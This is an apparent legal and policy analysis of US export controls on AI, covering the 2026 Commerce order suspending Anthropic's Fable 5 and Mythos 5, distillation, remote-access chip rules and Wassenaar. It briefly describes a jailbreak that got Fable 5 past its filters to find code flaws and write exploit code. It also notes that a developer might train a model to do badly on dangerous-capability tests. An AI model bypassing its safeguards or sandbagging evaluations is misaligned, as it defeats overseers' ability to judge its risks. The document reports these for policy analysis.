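Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and planned to rescind it. According to Holland & Knight, the text stayed in the regulations until the rule of November 19, 2026 removed both 4E091 and its companion rule for foreign-made weights. 4E091 was therefore still formally in force in June 2026, but using it would have meant reviving a Biden-era rule that the administration had denounced and applying it to every developer above the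 threshold.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the general public with strong filters against dangerous cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who use it to find and fix software weaknesses.

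On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. It required Anthropic to get a license before exporting either model to any destination or giving access to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Lutnick also threatened civil and criminal penalties. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*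 that the Biden administration had generally exempted foreigners inside the country from its controls on emerging technology because it worried about the effect on American business.

Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

A second letter, on June 26, partly restored access to Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the letter exempted more than 100 American institutions, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick did not mention Fable 5. On June 30, after Anthropic had added a new safeguard and promised closer cooperation, the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese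 AI Models* notes that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules.

Anthropic and the US government disagree about why the government ordered access to Fable 5 suspended. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that in one case the model had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7.

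Government sources describe Anthropic as unwilling to take a warning seriously. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. David Sacks wrote that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or take the model down, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. According to The Spectator Australia, Anthropic denies refusing to fix anything and says nobody gave it specific flaws to fix. A source at the company told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to shut the models down, and would not describe the threat.

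Anthropic's technical argument is stronger. It named the models it had tested, and the government has published no test that contradicts it. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, also thought the response was disproportionate. But officials had reason to worry about more than this one jailbreak. Only Fable 5's filters kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5, and if Amazon could get past them in a minor way within two days, someone else might later get past them in a serious way. That is a reason to have a rule on safeguards for powerful models, which the United States did not have.

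### The legal basis

Lutnick's letter cited two provisions. The first, section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act, lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The section also calls for an interagency process, with a public comment period, to identify those technologies. Commerce put AI on a list of candidates in 2018, so it could argue that the process had begun, but it had not consulted the public about these models.

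The second was section 744.22 of the EAR, under which BIS can require a license for any item subject to the EAR when there is an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use in certain countries, including China and Russia. Its appeal was that Commerce needed no list entry for the models. But the section requires a connection to military intelligence in those countries, and it is hard to see how it supports a license requirement for a Canadian programmer in Toronto. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for applying that concern to every foreign person.

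Both provisions also assume that export law covers the model. If the model is technology, the statutory test is whether it is "necessary" for developing, producing or using some other item, and Mayer Brown notes that the regulations use the word "required". Required technology is the part peculiarly responsible for an item's controlled performance. For example, drawings of a centrifuge rotor are required technology, but a calculus textbook is not, even though engineers need calculus to design the rotor. A general-purpose model looks more like the textbook, and the letter did not identify any item that it was required for.

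Commerce could have tried to cite an entry on its control list. Since March 2022 the list has covered technology for developing intrusion software, which is roughly software that defeats a computer's defenses to extract data or run outside commands. A model that writes working exploits is much closer to that technology than a textbook is. But Anthropic's tests suggest that the exploit in Amazon's report could have been produced without Fable 5, and the entry exempts the disclosure of vulnerabilities to people who can fix them.

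In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. He has also suggested treating each of a model's answers as technology, since an answer can contain information needed to build a controlled item. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that the letter restricted the models, not particular answers, and that BIS has said potential access to information is not a release of it. There is also disagreement over whether using a model over a network can be an export.

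The same essay argues that Anthropic could plausibly have relied on the exception for published software, because so many people could use Fable 5. That argument seems weak. Users could send questions to the service, but Anthropic had not published the weights, and nobody could copy or pass on the model itself.

No court has ruled on these questions. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued on June 23 after its developers in Canada lost access to Fable 5. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports that Legion asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside. The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from the usual statute for challenging federal agencies, so a plaintiff has to show that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution. MLex's *Anthropic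 customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion argued the order exceeded both that act and the emergency economic powers act. Sawicki's *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (2026) reported on July 7 that Legion dropped the case within days of the news that the government had lifted the controls. The government could therefore send the same kind of letter again without contradicting any ruling.

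### Ways of drawing the line

A future rule could select models by training compute, by performance in tests of dangerous abilities, or by name. Compute is the easiest to administer because a developer can estimate it with one multiplication before training starts. Tests come closer to measuring what officials care about. Naming a model is fastest. The June letter arrived three days after Anthropic's release, before any rulemaking could have started.

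Each method has trouble with a distilled model (the student), which a developer trains on the answers of another model (the teacher). In January 2025, DeepSeek took an existing open model with 32 billion weights, made by Alibaba, and trained it further on about 800,000 examples generated mostly by its own R1 model. The distilled model scored 72.6 percent on a competition mathematics exam, ahead of OpenAI's o1-mini at 63.6 percent. Alibaba's original training had taken roughly 3.5 × 10^24 operations, and the extra training added very little, so the distilled model would have been far below the 4E091 threshold. A rule could add the teacher's compute to the student's, but a developer who trains on answers from someone else's service usually doesn't know how much compute the teacher used. A letter naming the teacher would not cover the student either, because the student is a different model.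 Tests work best here because distillation copies some abilities better than others, and a student that excels at mathematics may be useless for hacking, in which case there is no reason to control it.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little more for a special purpose, can make a model much more dangerous with almost no extra compute. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn in *Beyond the Binary* that users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model this way. A compute threshold would treat the model as nearly identical before and after. Tests would distinguish the two versions, but officials would have to decide which one to test. For example, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 belong in the same class as files of weights, because whoever held the file could discard Fable 5's filters, but they are very different as services. A test for an export of weights should therefore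 use the model without its safeguards, while a test for remote access can fairly include them.

The hardest case to classify is a model that matches last year's best but took less compute to train. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, performance that took 10^26 operations to reach takes 10^25 a little over two years later. BIS could lower the threshold to keep up, but the threshold would then cover more and more small developers whose models do nothing unusual.

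A capability test would catch the cheap model if its standard stayed fixed. An administration official told Axios that anything at "Mythos level or above" would have to go through the government. But other countries' models will reach the same level. Commerce's own testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. On July 16, five weeks after the order, Moonshot's Kimi K3 passed Fable 5 on a major coding leaderboard, according to National Law Review. A fixed capability standard would still require an American company to get a license while its Chinese competitor published its model. Under the incremental-risk test that Hoefer describes, the American model should become exportable without a license once foreigners can download its equal.

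Tests are also less precise than they look. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* cites a simulated cyberattack by the UK's AI Security Institute, which GPT-5.5 completed in two of ten tries and an earlier Mythos model in three. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 percent, so these results can't justify a legal line between the two models. Running the simulation hundreds of times would narrow that range, but a developer might still train a model to do badly on it to stay below the line.

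Designating models by name requires no threshold, so officials can add a cheap or fine-tuned model whenever they notice it. But they will probably miss most such models, and a developer in Beijing has little reason to obey. American developers do respond, even those who receive no letter. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. One person familiar with the events told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime." Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes Rozenshtein's complaint that the government has enormous power here and no coherent standard for using it.

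The most workable arrangement would use compute to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide which models need a license. A second trigger, such as a high score on public benchmarks, would bring in models trained with little compute. Letters would remain for emergencies, with an expiry date. As a step in this direction, Mayer Brown suggests publishing the technical parameters under ECCN 0Y521, a holding category for items that BIS wants to control before it has written a permanent entry. In January 2020, BIS used this category for software that trains neural networks to find objects in satellite images, and described the software's functions narrowly enough for a company to check whether its own product was covered. A general-purpose model would be much harder to describe, but developers would learn more from even a rough published standard than they did from the June letter.

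### Why publication ends control

Published technology and software are generally outside the EAR, and so is the act of publishing them. Chan Robles' *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734* reproduces official guidance that a researcher needs no license to send a paper to a foreign publisher, because the transaction will make its contents public. Under 4E091, which covered model weights, an American company would therefore have needed permission to send the weights of its best closed model to one laboratory in Shanghai, but not to post the same file online for anyone to download.

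Congress or BIS could change the exemption, but that would not recover copies of the weights that people had already downloaded. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum, and developers were soon running modified versions on laptops. Neither Meta nor any government could remotely disable those copies.

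Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees that developers lose control of a model when they publish it, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The most obvious is before publication, when a single company holds the file and can still test it, delay its release or keep it closed. Another is computing power, because training a frontier model takes thousands of controlled chips, and serving a large one to millions of people takes thousands more, even if the weights are free. Neither chokepoint helps much against a small group running a finished model for its own purposes, which may take only a handful of chips.

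Controls could also target hosting companies, an option American officials have considered for Chinese models. A Lawfare essay describes proposals to make companies liable for hosting these models, and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that sanctions are "on the table". It also notes that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations signed a letter against broad restrictions. Export law is poorly suited to restricting the use of Chinese models in the United States. The Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that need special permission to receive American goods, restricts what Americans send to a company like Moonshot, but doesn't prevent them from downloading the models it releases for free.

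Some critics of a ban still want open models to face scrutiny. Tech Policy Press calls a ban a terrible idea but argues that open-model developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks, as closed-model developers do. Another Just Security essay recommends judging open models one at a time, because a general export control would force developers to check every user's identity, which would end the models' openness. It adds that such a control would do little about domestic misuse. Both proposals depend on action before release, and neither can reach developers in countries that do not adopt it. China may restrict its own developers for other reasons. Thorbecke's *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* describes a proposal from Beijing for new export controls that could cut off the supply of Chinese open models.

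### Licensing and free speech

If the US government required a license to publish weights, developers would challenge the requirement under the First Amendment. They would start from the encryption cases of the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption software as a munition. Philip Karn, an engineer, asked to export a book on cryptography that included printed source code. The State Department allowed the book but refused to let him export the same code on a floppy disk, and a federal district court upheld the refusal in 1996.

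Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had more success. The State Department had told him he needed a license to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that his source code was speech because cryptographers use code to explain ideas to one another. It found that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking, because officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadlines, and applicants could not go to court if they lost. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. A few months later another appeals court, in *Junger v. Daley*, also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

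Model weights have a weaker claim to protection as speech than Bernstein's program did. People write source code and read it to learn how something works, while a reader learns very little from a file of billions of numbers. The Ninth Circuit panel was also careful not to hold that all software is expressive. However, researchers do study published weights to find out how models work, and people want to read the text that models produce. A court might treat weights as speech but let the law restrict what they do, as another appeals court did in 2001 with a program for decrypting DVDs. Under that approach, a narrow rule about models that can help build biological weapons would probably survive, but a rule against publishing any large model might not.

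In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) concludes that nobody knows whether weights are speech, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system anyway. That is good advice even if the courts decide that weights are not speech. The June 2026 letter had the same defects that the panel found in Bernstein's case. It applied "until further notice" and gave no criteria for a license, and the statute allows little judicial review. Published standards, a deadline for officials and quick access to a judge would also help a company that only wants to know whether it can launch a product. After 2000, the encryption rules required even less, and people could post encryption source code freely as long as they notified the government. A similar notice before the release of powerful weights would give officials time to run tests, but not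 the power to stop the release.

### Distillation as a way around the controls

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies issued an advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. To distill a model, a company opens many accounts with an American service, asks millions of questions, and trains its own model on the replies, so it doesn't have to steal any files. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks, so the individual accounts might not look suspicious.

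A control on weights doesn't prevent distillation, because the American weights are never transferred. Even if BIS had enforced 4E091, the entry's rule for foreign-made weights would not have covered a student model that needed fewer than 10^26 operations. Distillation breaks the terms of service of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, but a contract lawsuit is a weak threat to a company in Hangzhou. The Harvard Law Review essay predicts that Commerce will argue that the risk of distillation makes access to a model equivalent to a release of its technology. The essay considers this argument unconvincing, because engineers can also laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations don't treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

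How much Chinese developers have gained from distillation is uncertain. Reuters reported in November that one US official considered it the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The latter view is more plausible, because a student model must already be good to benefit from a teacher model's answers, and DeepSeek and Alibaba had built strong base models themselves. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, which it is, since American companies distill their own large models to make cheaper ones. But a developer can publish a distilled model like any other, and people who never had an account with an American company can then download, for free and without safeguards, abilities that the company had kept on its own servers.

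## Whether remote use counts as an export

A company in Shanghai that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips can rent time on them in another country and use them over the internet. For most of the history of cloud computing, BIS held that such a rental was not an export. In November 2026 it began requiring licenses for data centers outside the United States to rent large amounts of AI computing power to Chinese companies. It treated these rentals as a use of previously exported chips, but still did not classify them as exports.

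### The advisory opinions

BIS set out its older view in advisory opinions, letters that tell a company how the rules apply to the facts it has described. In January 2009, BIS (2009) answered questions about services that ran programs on their customers' data. It reasoned that a provider of computing capacity ships no goods, software or technology to the customer. Only the customer's data and the results cross the border. The service was therefore outside the EAR, and the provider did not have to ask customers their nationality.

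A provider that sent customers controlled software or unpublished technical manuals would still be exporting them. American providers also needed a license for any service they knew would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. In export law, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable. But the company that wrote to BIS had explained that a provider could not see what its customers were running, so a provider would rarely have known enough to need a license.

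In January 2011 BIS applied the same reasoning to a cloud company whose foreign network administrators might see controlled technology that customers had stored. BIS concluded that because the company was not an exporter, it could not be making a deemed export, which is a disclosure to a foreign person inside the United States. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) objected that anyone who gives a foreigner access to controlled technology makes a deemed export, whether or not they export anything else. The objection seems right, because BIS considered what kind of business the provider was in rather than what its administrators could read.

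BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the position to software that customers use on a server without downloading it. BIS again found that no software was exported, though it acknowledged that technology might be. As a result, some foreign governments could use encryption software on an American server without the license they would have needed to download it.

The opinions covered only the EAR. The Treasury Department's sanctions restrict services as well as goods, and Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* points out that a cloud provider with a customer in Iran would violate those rules by exporting a service, even if BIS saw no export of software. China is not under a comparable general embargo, so the BIS position usually determined whether remote use by Chinese customers was restricted.

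### The argument for controlling access

The case against the older position has three premises:

1. The chip controls exist to deny certain buyers a capability, namely training and running powerful models.
2. Renting chips gives the customer that capability.
3. A control should cover every practical way of getting what it aims to deny.

If all three are true, the controls should cover renting.

BIS's stated reasons for its chip thresholds support the first premise, since they concern what powerful chips can do for weapons design and military planning. But the statute serves that purpose by regulating items, and many services that involve no item also deliver capability. A Malaysian engineering firm could run an aerodynamic simulation for a Chinese customer and email the results. If the statute controlled capability itself, the simulation would need a license too, and so might much ordinary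 consulting.

The second premise is nearly true of training. For an engineer in Shanghai, training a model over a network is much the same whether the chips are in the next building or in Johor. But a renter cannot resell the chips or put them in a vehicle. It also loses access to them when the operator ends the contract, although it can download the finished weights and keep them. An army would hesitate to process secret intelligence on a machine that a foreign company can inspect. So renting gives a commercial AI developer most of what it wants from a chip, but gives a military user rather less.

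Practice supports the third premise. The National Law Review reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers of AI chips as Washington tightened its controls on China, partly because data centers there were selling computing power to Chinese companies. A ban on buying chips that still allows unlimited renting mostly changes where the chips are located. But controlling every rental would burden thousands of small customers and deny China very little. Pushing large customers away also has a drawback, because a Chinese company leaves usage records when it rents from a foreign operator but not when it buys smuggled chips or Huawei's.

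The argument is fairly strong for large rentals used in training and weak for small ones. It gives a government worried about exports a reason to control renting, but it does not show that renting is an export. Congress or BIS could control renting without broadening the definition of "export".

### The November 2026 rule

BIS (2026) announced the rule "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" on November 15, and it took effect on November 19. BIS says the rule is intended to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the restrictions on chip shipments. It also says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule. Johnson's *Commerce moves to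 place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that Commerce relied on the 2018 act to skip the usual advance notice and comment. Comments are open until January 19, 2027, but companies must comply in the meantime.

The core of the rule is a new end-use control, section 744.24 of the EAR. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips or servers needs a license if they know the hardware is going to a data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to or for companies based in a restricted country. A company counts as based there if its ultimate parent is based there. The data center can be anywhere outside the United States. No license exceptions apply, and BIS reviews applications case by case.

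Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

That is about 95 servers of eight chips each, which together draw roughly a megawatt. Fewer chips are needed to reach the limit with newer hardware. The National Law Review calculates that 223 B300s would reach it, or four of Nvidia's 72-chip B300 racks.

The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule set a higher limit in its exception for small orders, which allowed 26,900,000 TPP per customer per year, or about 1,700 H100s. That limit applied to yearly shipments, so one buyer could have accumulated about 5,100 H100s in three years. The new threshold applies to the computing power that a data center makes available to restricted companies, regardless of how many years it took to install.

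The 758-chip limit leaves room for fine-tuning, research and ordinary business use, but a developer that stays below it at one site will not keep up with frontier developers. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, 758 chips could repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3 model in about four months. They would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold that the Diffusion Rule had used for model weights.

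The rule adds up a customer's access across data centers that share resources and workloads as a unified whole, including through digital links, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the customer's chips among such sites. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that it is less clear whether operators must also add up access by separate customers. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s from the same data center. Together they have 15.8 million TPP, which is over the limit, but each has only 1.6 million. The phrase "to or for companies" favors adding them up. If BIS reads it that way, a small Chinese customer could create a license requirement by pushing the combined total over the limit.

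The definition may also leave a way around the rule. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators and stay below the limit at every one. Slow connections between the sites would make it difficult to train a single model across them, but the developer could easily use them to run a finished model or to generate practice problems and graded answers for training the next one. BIS might respond that the developer's own software links the sites, but each operator would see only its own 700 chips.

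**"To or for" a restricted company.** In the preamble, BIS explains that the control also applies when a data center's customer is from elsewhere but trains models for a company based in a restricted country, takes part in training them, or provides models to it. Holland & Knight observe that this increases the customer diligence the rule requires. A data center must now find out whom its customers work for, as well as who owns them.

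The license requirement depends on what the seller knows, so a seller might prefer not to ask questions. The rule removes that advantage. BIS expects the seller to find out how the data center screens its customers, including for indirect ownership or control from a restricted country. If the data center cannot or will not answer, the seller is presumed to know about the forbidden use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping. This is hard on operators that are contractually bound to keep customer information confidential, because an honest inability to answer is treated the same as a refusal. Without the presumption, however, operators with the worst records would have an advantage.

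A change of use can bring chips under the rule after delivery. If a data center in Norway buys 2,000 H100s for European customers and later offers half of them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer. Whoever holds the chips at that point needs a license, even if they had no part in the original sale. Suppliers that ship without a license must warn the recipient of this requirement in writing, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

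Data centers that were already providing "significant" computing power to restricted companies have a 90-day window, ending February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue, or they "face future export restrictions." Applying by that date is not enough. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), BIS has not explained what happens to an operator whose application is still pending, or which factors will decide the case-by-case review.

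**Recommender systems.** No license is needed if the data center's computing power serves only a commercial recommender system, which ranks, filters or suggests products or content, and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. A Chinese video app could use this exemption for the system that chooses the next clip, but not for one that also writes captions, because the exemption excludes any system that generates new content. Katten points out that the preamble conflicts with the regulation: under the preamble, operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days and then need a license. The regulation would normally prevail over its preamble, but an operator with a large contract at stake would want BIS to confirm that.

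The rule does not cover chips in the United States, because BIS attached the control to exported hardware and these chips were never exported. Under section 744.24, a Chinese company that may rent only 757 H100s in Malaysia without a license can rent 10,000 in Virginia. This makes little sense as a way of denying capability, though American officials can at least investigate a data center in Virginia more easily.

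### An older control with a new reading

Since October 2023, section 744.23 has required a license to export advanced chips "for an entity" based in a restricted country. In the preamble, BIS also now maintains that this requirement has always covered chips for data centers where such a company was the buyer, or was the exclusive or main remote user, with more than 50 percent of the computing power. It advises companies that broke the requirement to report themselves.

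Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about earlier deployments contestable. The words "for an entity" can be read as BIS reads them, and that reading is persuasive when a Chinese company pays for the chips and orders them in a local firm's name. It is harder to accept for a tenant that happens to use 51 percent of a building. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) gives a different account of the law before November, in which US export controls did not bar data centers from offering remote access to customers in places where the chips themselves would have needed a license. A company that relied on the 2009 opinion could argue that it had no fair warning, and a court would probably take that argument seriously before upholding a penalty.

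The reading also matters for future sales because it depends on the share of a data center's chips that a Chinese company uses rather than on the data center's total processing performance. A small data center with 100 H100s is far below 12,000,000 TPP, but if a Chinese company uses 60 of them, the older control applies.

### Licenses by destination

The new license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of how the buyer plans to use the chips. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. When it reviews applications, it will consider each country's export controls and cooperation with BIS. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. According to Legal 500's account of the rule, such shipments to about 45 countries need a license.

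Because of the exemption for buyers with a US headquarters or parent, an American cloud company can equip a data center in Johor without a license, while a Malaysian or Japanese competitor there has to apply for one. The exporter must report the exempt sales monthly. The exemption doesn't extend to section 744.24, so the American company, like any other, needs a license to rent more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese customers in Johor.

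The rules are looser for the United Arab Emirates. Most shipments there need a license, but BIS reviews applications under a presumption of approval, and no license is needed if the recipient and all the end users are on a list of approved entities. An approved operator in Abu Dhabi would still need a license to rent 1,000 H100s to a company from Shenzhen, because being on the list does not override the data center control.

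### Whether BIS had the authority

WilmerHale's main objection to the claim that BIS can already control remote access is that BIS seemed to believe it needed a new law. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would add remote access to the activities that the 2018 act lets it control. The official summary, reproduced in Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*, defines remote access as a foreign person's access, through a network connection, to an item under US jurisdiction. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, and it then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. It had not become law by early December, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless the Senate acts first.

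The bill would go further than the rule by letting BIS require a license for remote access itself, including access to a server in Virginia, where no exported hardware is involved. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes a perceived gap in BIS's authority that helped the bill pass the House. The rule fills only part of that gap. An agency can also support a bill to settle doubt about existing law, so BIS's support is only modest evidence that existing law falls short.

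The 2018 act gives BIS a better argument than the agency's critics acknowledge, because the act's definition of an in-country transfer already included a change of end-use. If a Norwegian bank used a chip in October and a Chinese company uses it to train a model in December, the chip's end-use has arguably changed, even though nobody has moved it.

BIS can also find support in its 2009 opinion, which held that exported hardware can carry limits on remote use even though remote use is not itself an export. One question concerned computers exported under a license exception that barred nationals of five countries, including Iran and North Korea, from using them remotely. BIS answered that such a restriction still applied when the computer provided a cloud service, even though the service was outside the EAR. It exempted only cloud systems where nobody could tell which machine a given user was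 on. An operator that leases 1,000 H100s to one customer for a year can usually tell which machines that customer is using.

BIS has a weaker legal case against arrangements that began before November 19. If a Malaysian data center has rented chips to the same Chinese company since 2024, the chips' use has not changed, so there is no new transfer to license. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the 90-day licenses would lift. The threat of future export restrictions may be enough in practice, since few operators can do without the next generation of Nvidia chips. BIS may have chosen that threat because it doubted that it could forbid the existing service.

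So the rule probably stands for new shipments and real changes of use, but is doubtful for old contracts and the 50 percent reading of the earlier control. Courts may never settle the question because of the limits on challenges to Commerce's decisions. Congress could remove much of the doubt by passing the Remote Access Security Act or the remote-use provisions that lawmakers want to attach to the defense bill.

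### A Chinese company renting in Malaysia

Suppose a Chinese company wants to rent 1,000 H100s, or 15.8 million TPP, from a Malaysian-owned data center in Johor. In 2025 the operator could reasonably have believed that neither the chips nor the rental needed a license, as long as the chips stayed in Johor. Now a supplier that ships new chips for the contract needs a license under both the Malaysian destination control and section 744.24. If the chips are already in Johor and the rental is new, the operator needs a license for the change of use. An older rental falls under the 90-day window.

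Cutting the contract to 700 chips brings it down to 11.1 million TPP and avoids section 744.24, as long as no other restricted customer counts toward the total. But if the data center has only 1,200 chips, the Chinese company is its main user, and the older control applies as BIS reads it. The operator could solve that problem by finding more customers from elsewhere, without reducing the Chinese company's computing power.

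BIS wrote the rule for this case, and the capability argument is strongest here. During the contract, the company gets nearly everything an owner would, and it keeps the weights afterwards. Case-by-case review is still milder than the presumption of denial that BIS applies to most direct sales of such chips to Chinese companies, but the difference is defensible because the operator can monitor a rental and end it.

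### A user calling a model through an API

A student in Shanghai who sends questions to a model receives text and controls no chips. Under the reasoning of the 2014 opinion, this use does not export the model's software, though an answer could contain controlled technology. The November rule does not change this, because it concerns companies and one user occupies a tiny fraction of a chip. The June 2026 order against Anthropic, however, required a license for such access.

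A corporate customer is a harder case. Suppose a French developer runs its model on 1,000 H100s in Sweden, and a Chinese bank accounts for 1 percent of the traffic. If answering through an API counts as "providing" a model, the developer is providing one to a company based in a restricted country. The computing power then exceeds the threshold if BIS attributes the whole cluster to the bank. If BIS attributes only the bank's share, about ten chips, the total is 158,000 TPP and nobody needs a license. The second reading fits a rule about significant computing power much better, because the first would count the same chips against every Chinese customer, however small.

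The capability argument is also weaker for API access. An API customer cannot train a new frontier model on the developer's chips, and the developer can refuse individual requests. What the customer gets depends on the model's abilities, which TPP does not measure. If Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act, BIS could write a rule on access to models themselves, but it would first have to decide which ones to control.

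### A non-Chinese company training for a Chinese one

Suppose a South Korean company rents 2,000 H100s in Japan and trains a model for a Chinese carmaker. No one in China logs in. A check of the South Korean company's ownership would find no Chinese owner, and the 2009 opinion would have treated the rental as an ordinary service. The company then sends the trained model's weights to the carmaker, and no list entry covers them.

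The new rule covers this arrangement because the training is "for" a restricted company, and 2,000 H100s come to 31.7 million TPP. The rule is right to cover it if the aim is to deny capability, since the carmaker ends up with the same file it would have had from renting the chips itself. But only the South Korean company knows the terms of its contract. The data center has to ask the company, and the chip supplier has to ask the data center, so a false answer from the company could mislead both.

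The rule can also fail because of timing. If the South Korean company trains the model for its own use and sells a copy to the carmaker a year later, nobody knew of a Chinese customer during training. BIS's phrase about providing models seems to cover the sale, but by then the training is over and the data center may have rented the same chips to someone else.

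## What other countries and multilateral regimes control

Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, and many pass through Singapore or Malaysia before they are used. Each government decides what its own customs officers look for. Governments agree on what to control mainly through the Wassenaar Arrangement, but its members wrote its computer entries for an earlier kind of machine. Since 2024, some members have added AI chips to their own control lists without waiting for the rest.

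### How Wassenaar works

Wassenaar replaced COCOM, a Cold War committee of 17 Western states in which each member could block another's sales to the Soviet bloc. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* gives December 1995 as the date of the agreement on a successor. Wassenaar members cannot veto each other's sales. They agree on lists of controlled items, and each government writes the lists into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. A member that refuses a license for a listed dual-use item tells the others. If another member approves essentially the same sale within three years, it must report the approval, but the sale can go ahead.

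Any member of the Wassenaar Arrangement can veto changes to its control lists, because changes require consensus. The 42 members include Russia, India and Turkey, according to the Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). China, Taiwan, Israel, Singapore and Malaysia are not members. Russia therefore helps write the lists that most other members use to restrict exports to it.

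The members can still agree on some changes. At their December 2025 plenary in Vienna, they updated entries on lasers, cameras and seabed surveying equipment, and dropped underwater lights and certain temperature sensors, which they no longer consider militarily significant. The chair reported no change on AI chips. The next plenary is due in Vienna in December 2026.

### Which entries touch AI hardware

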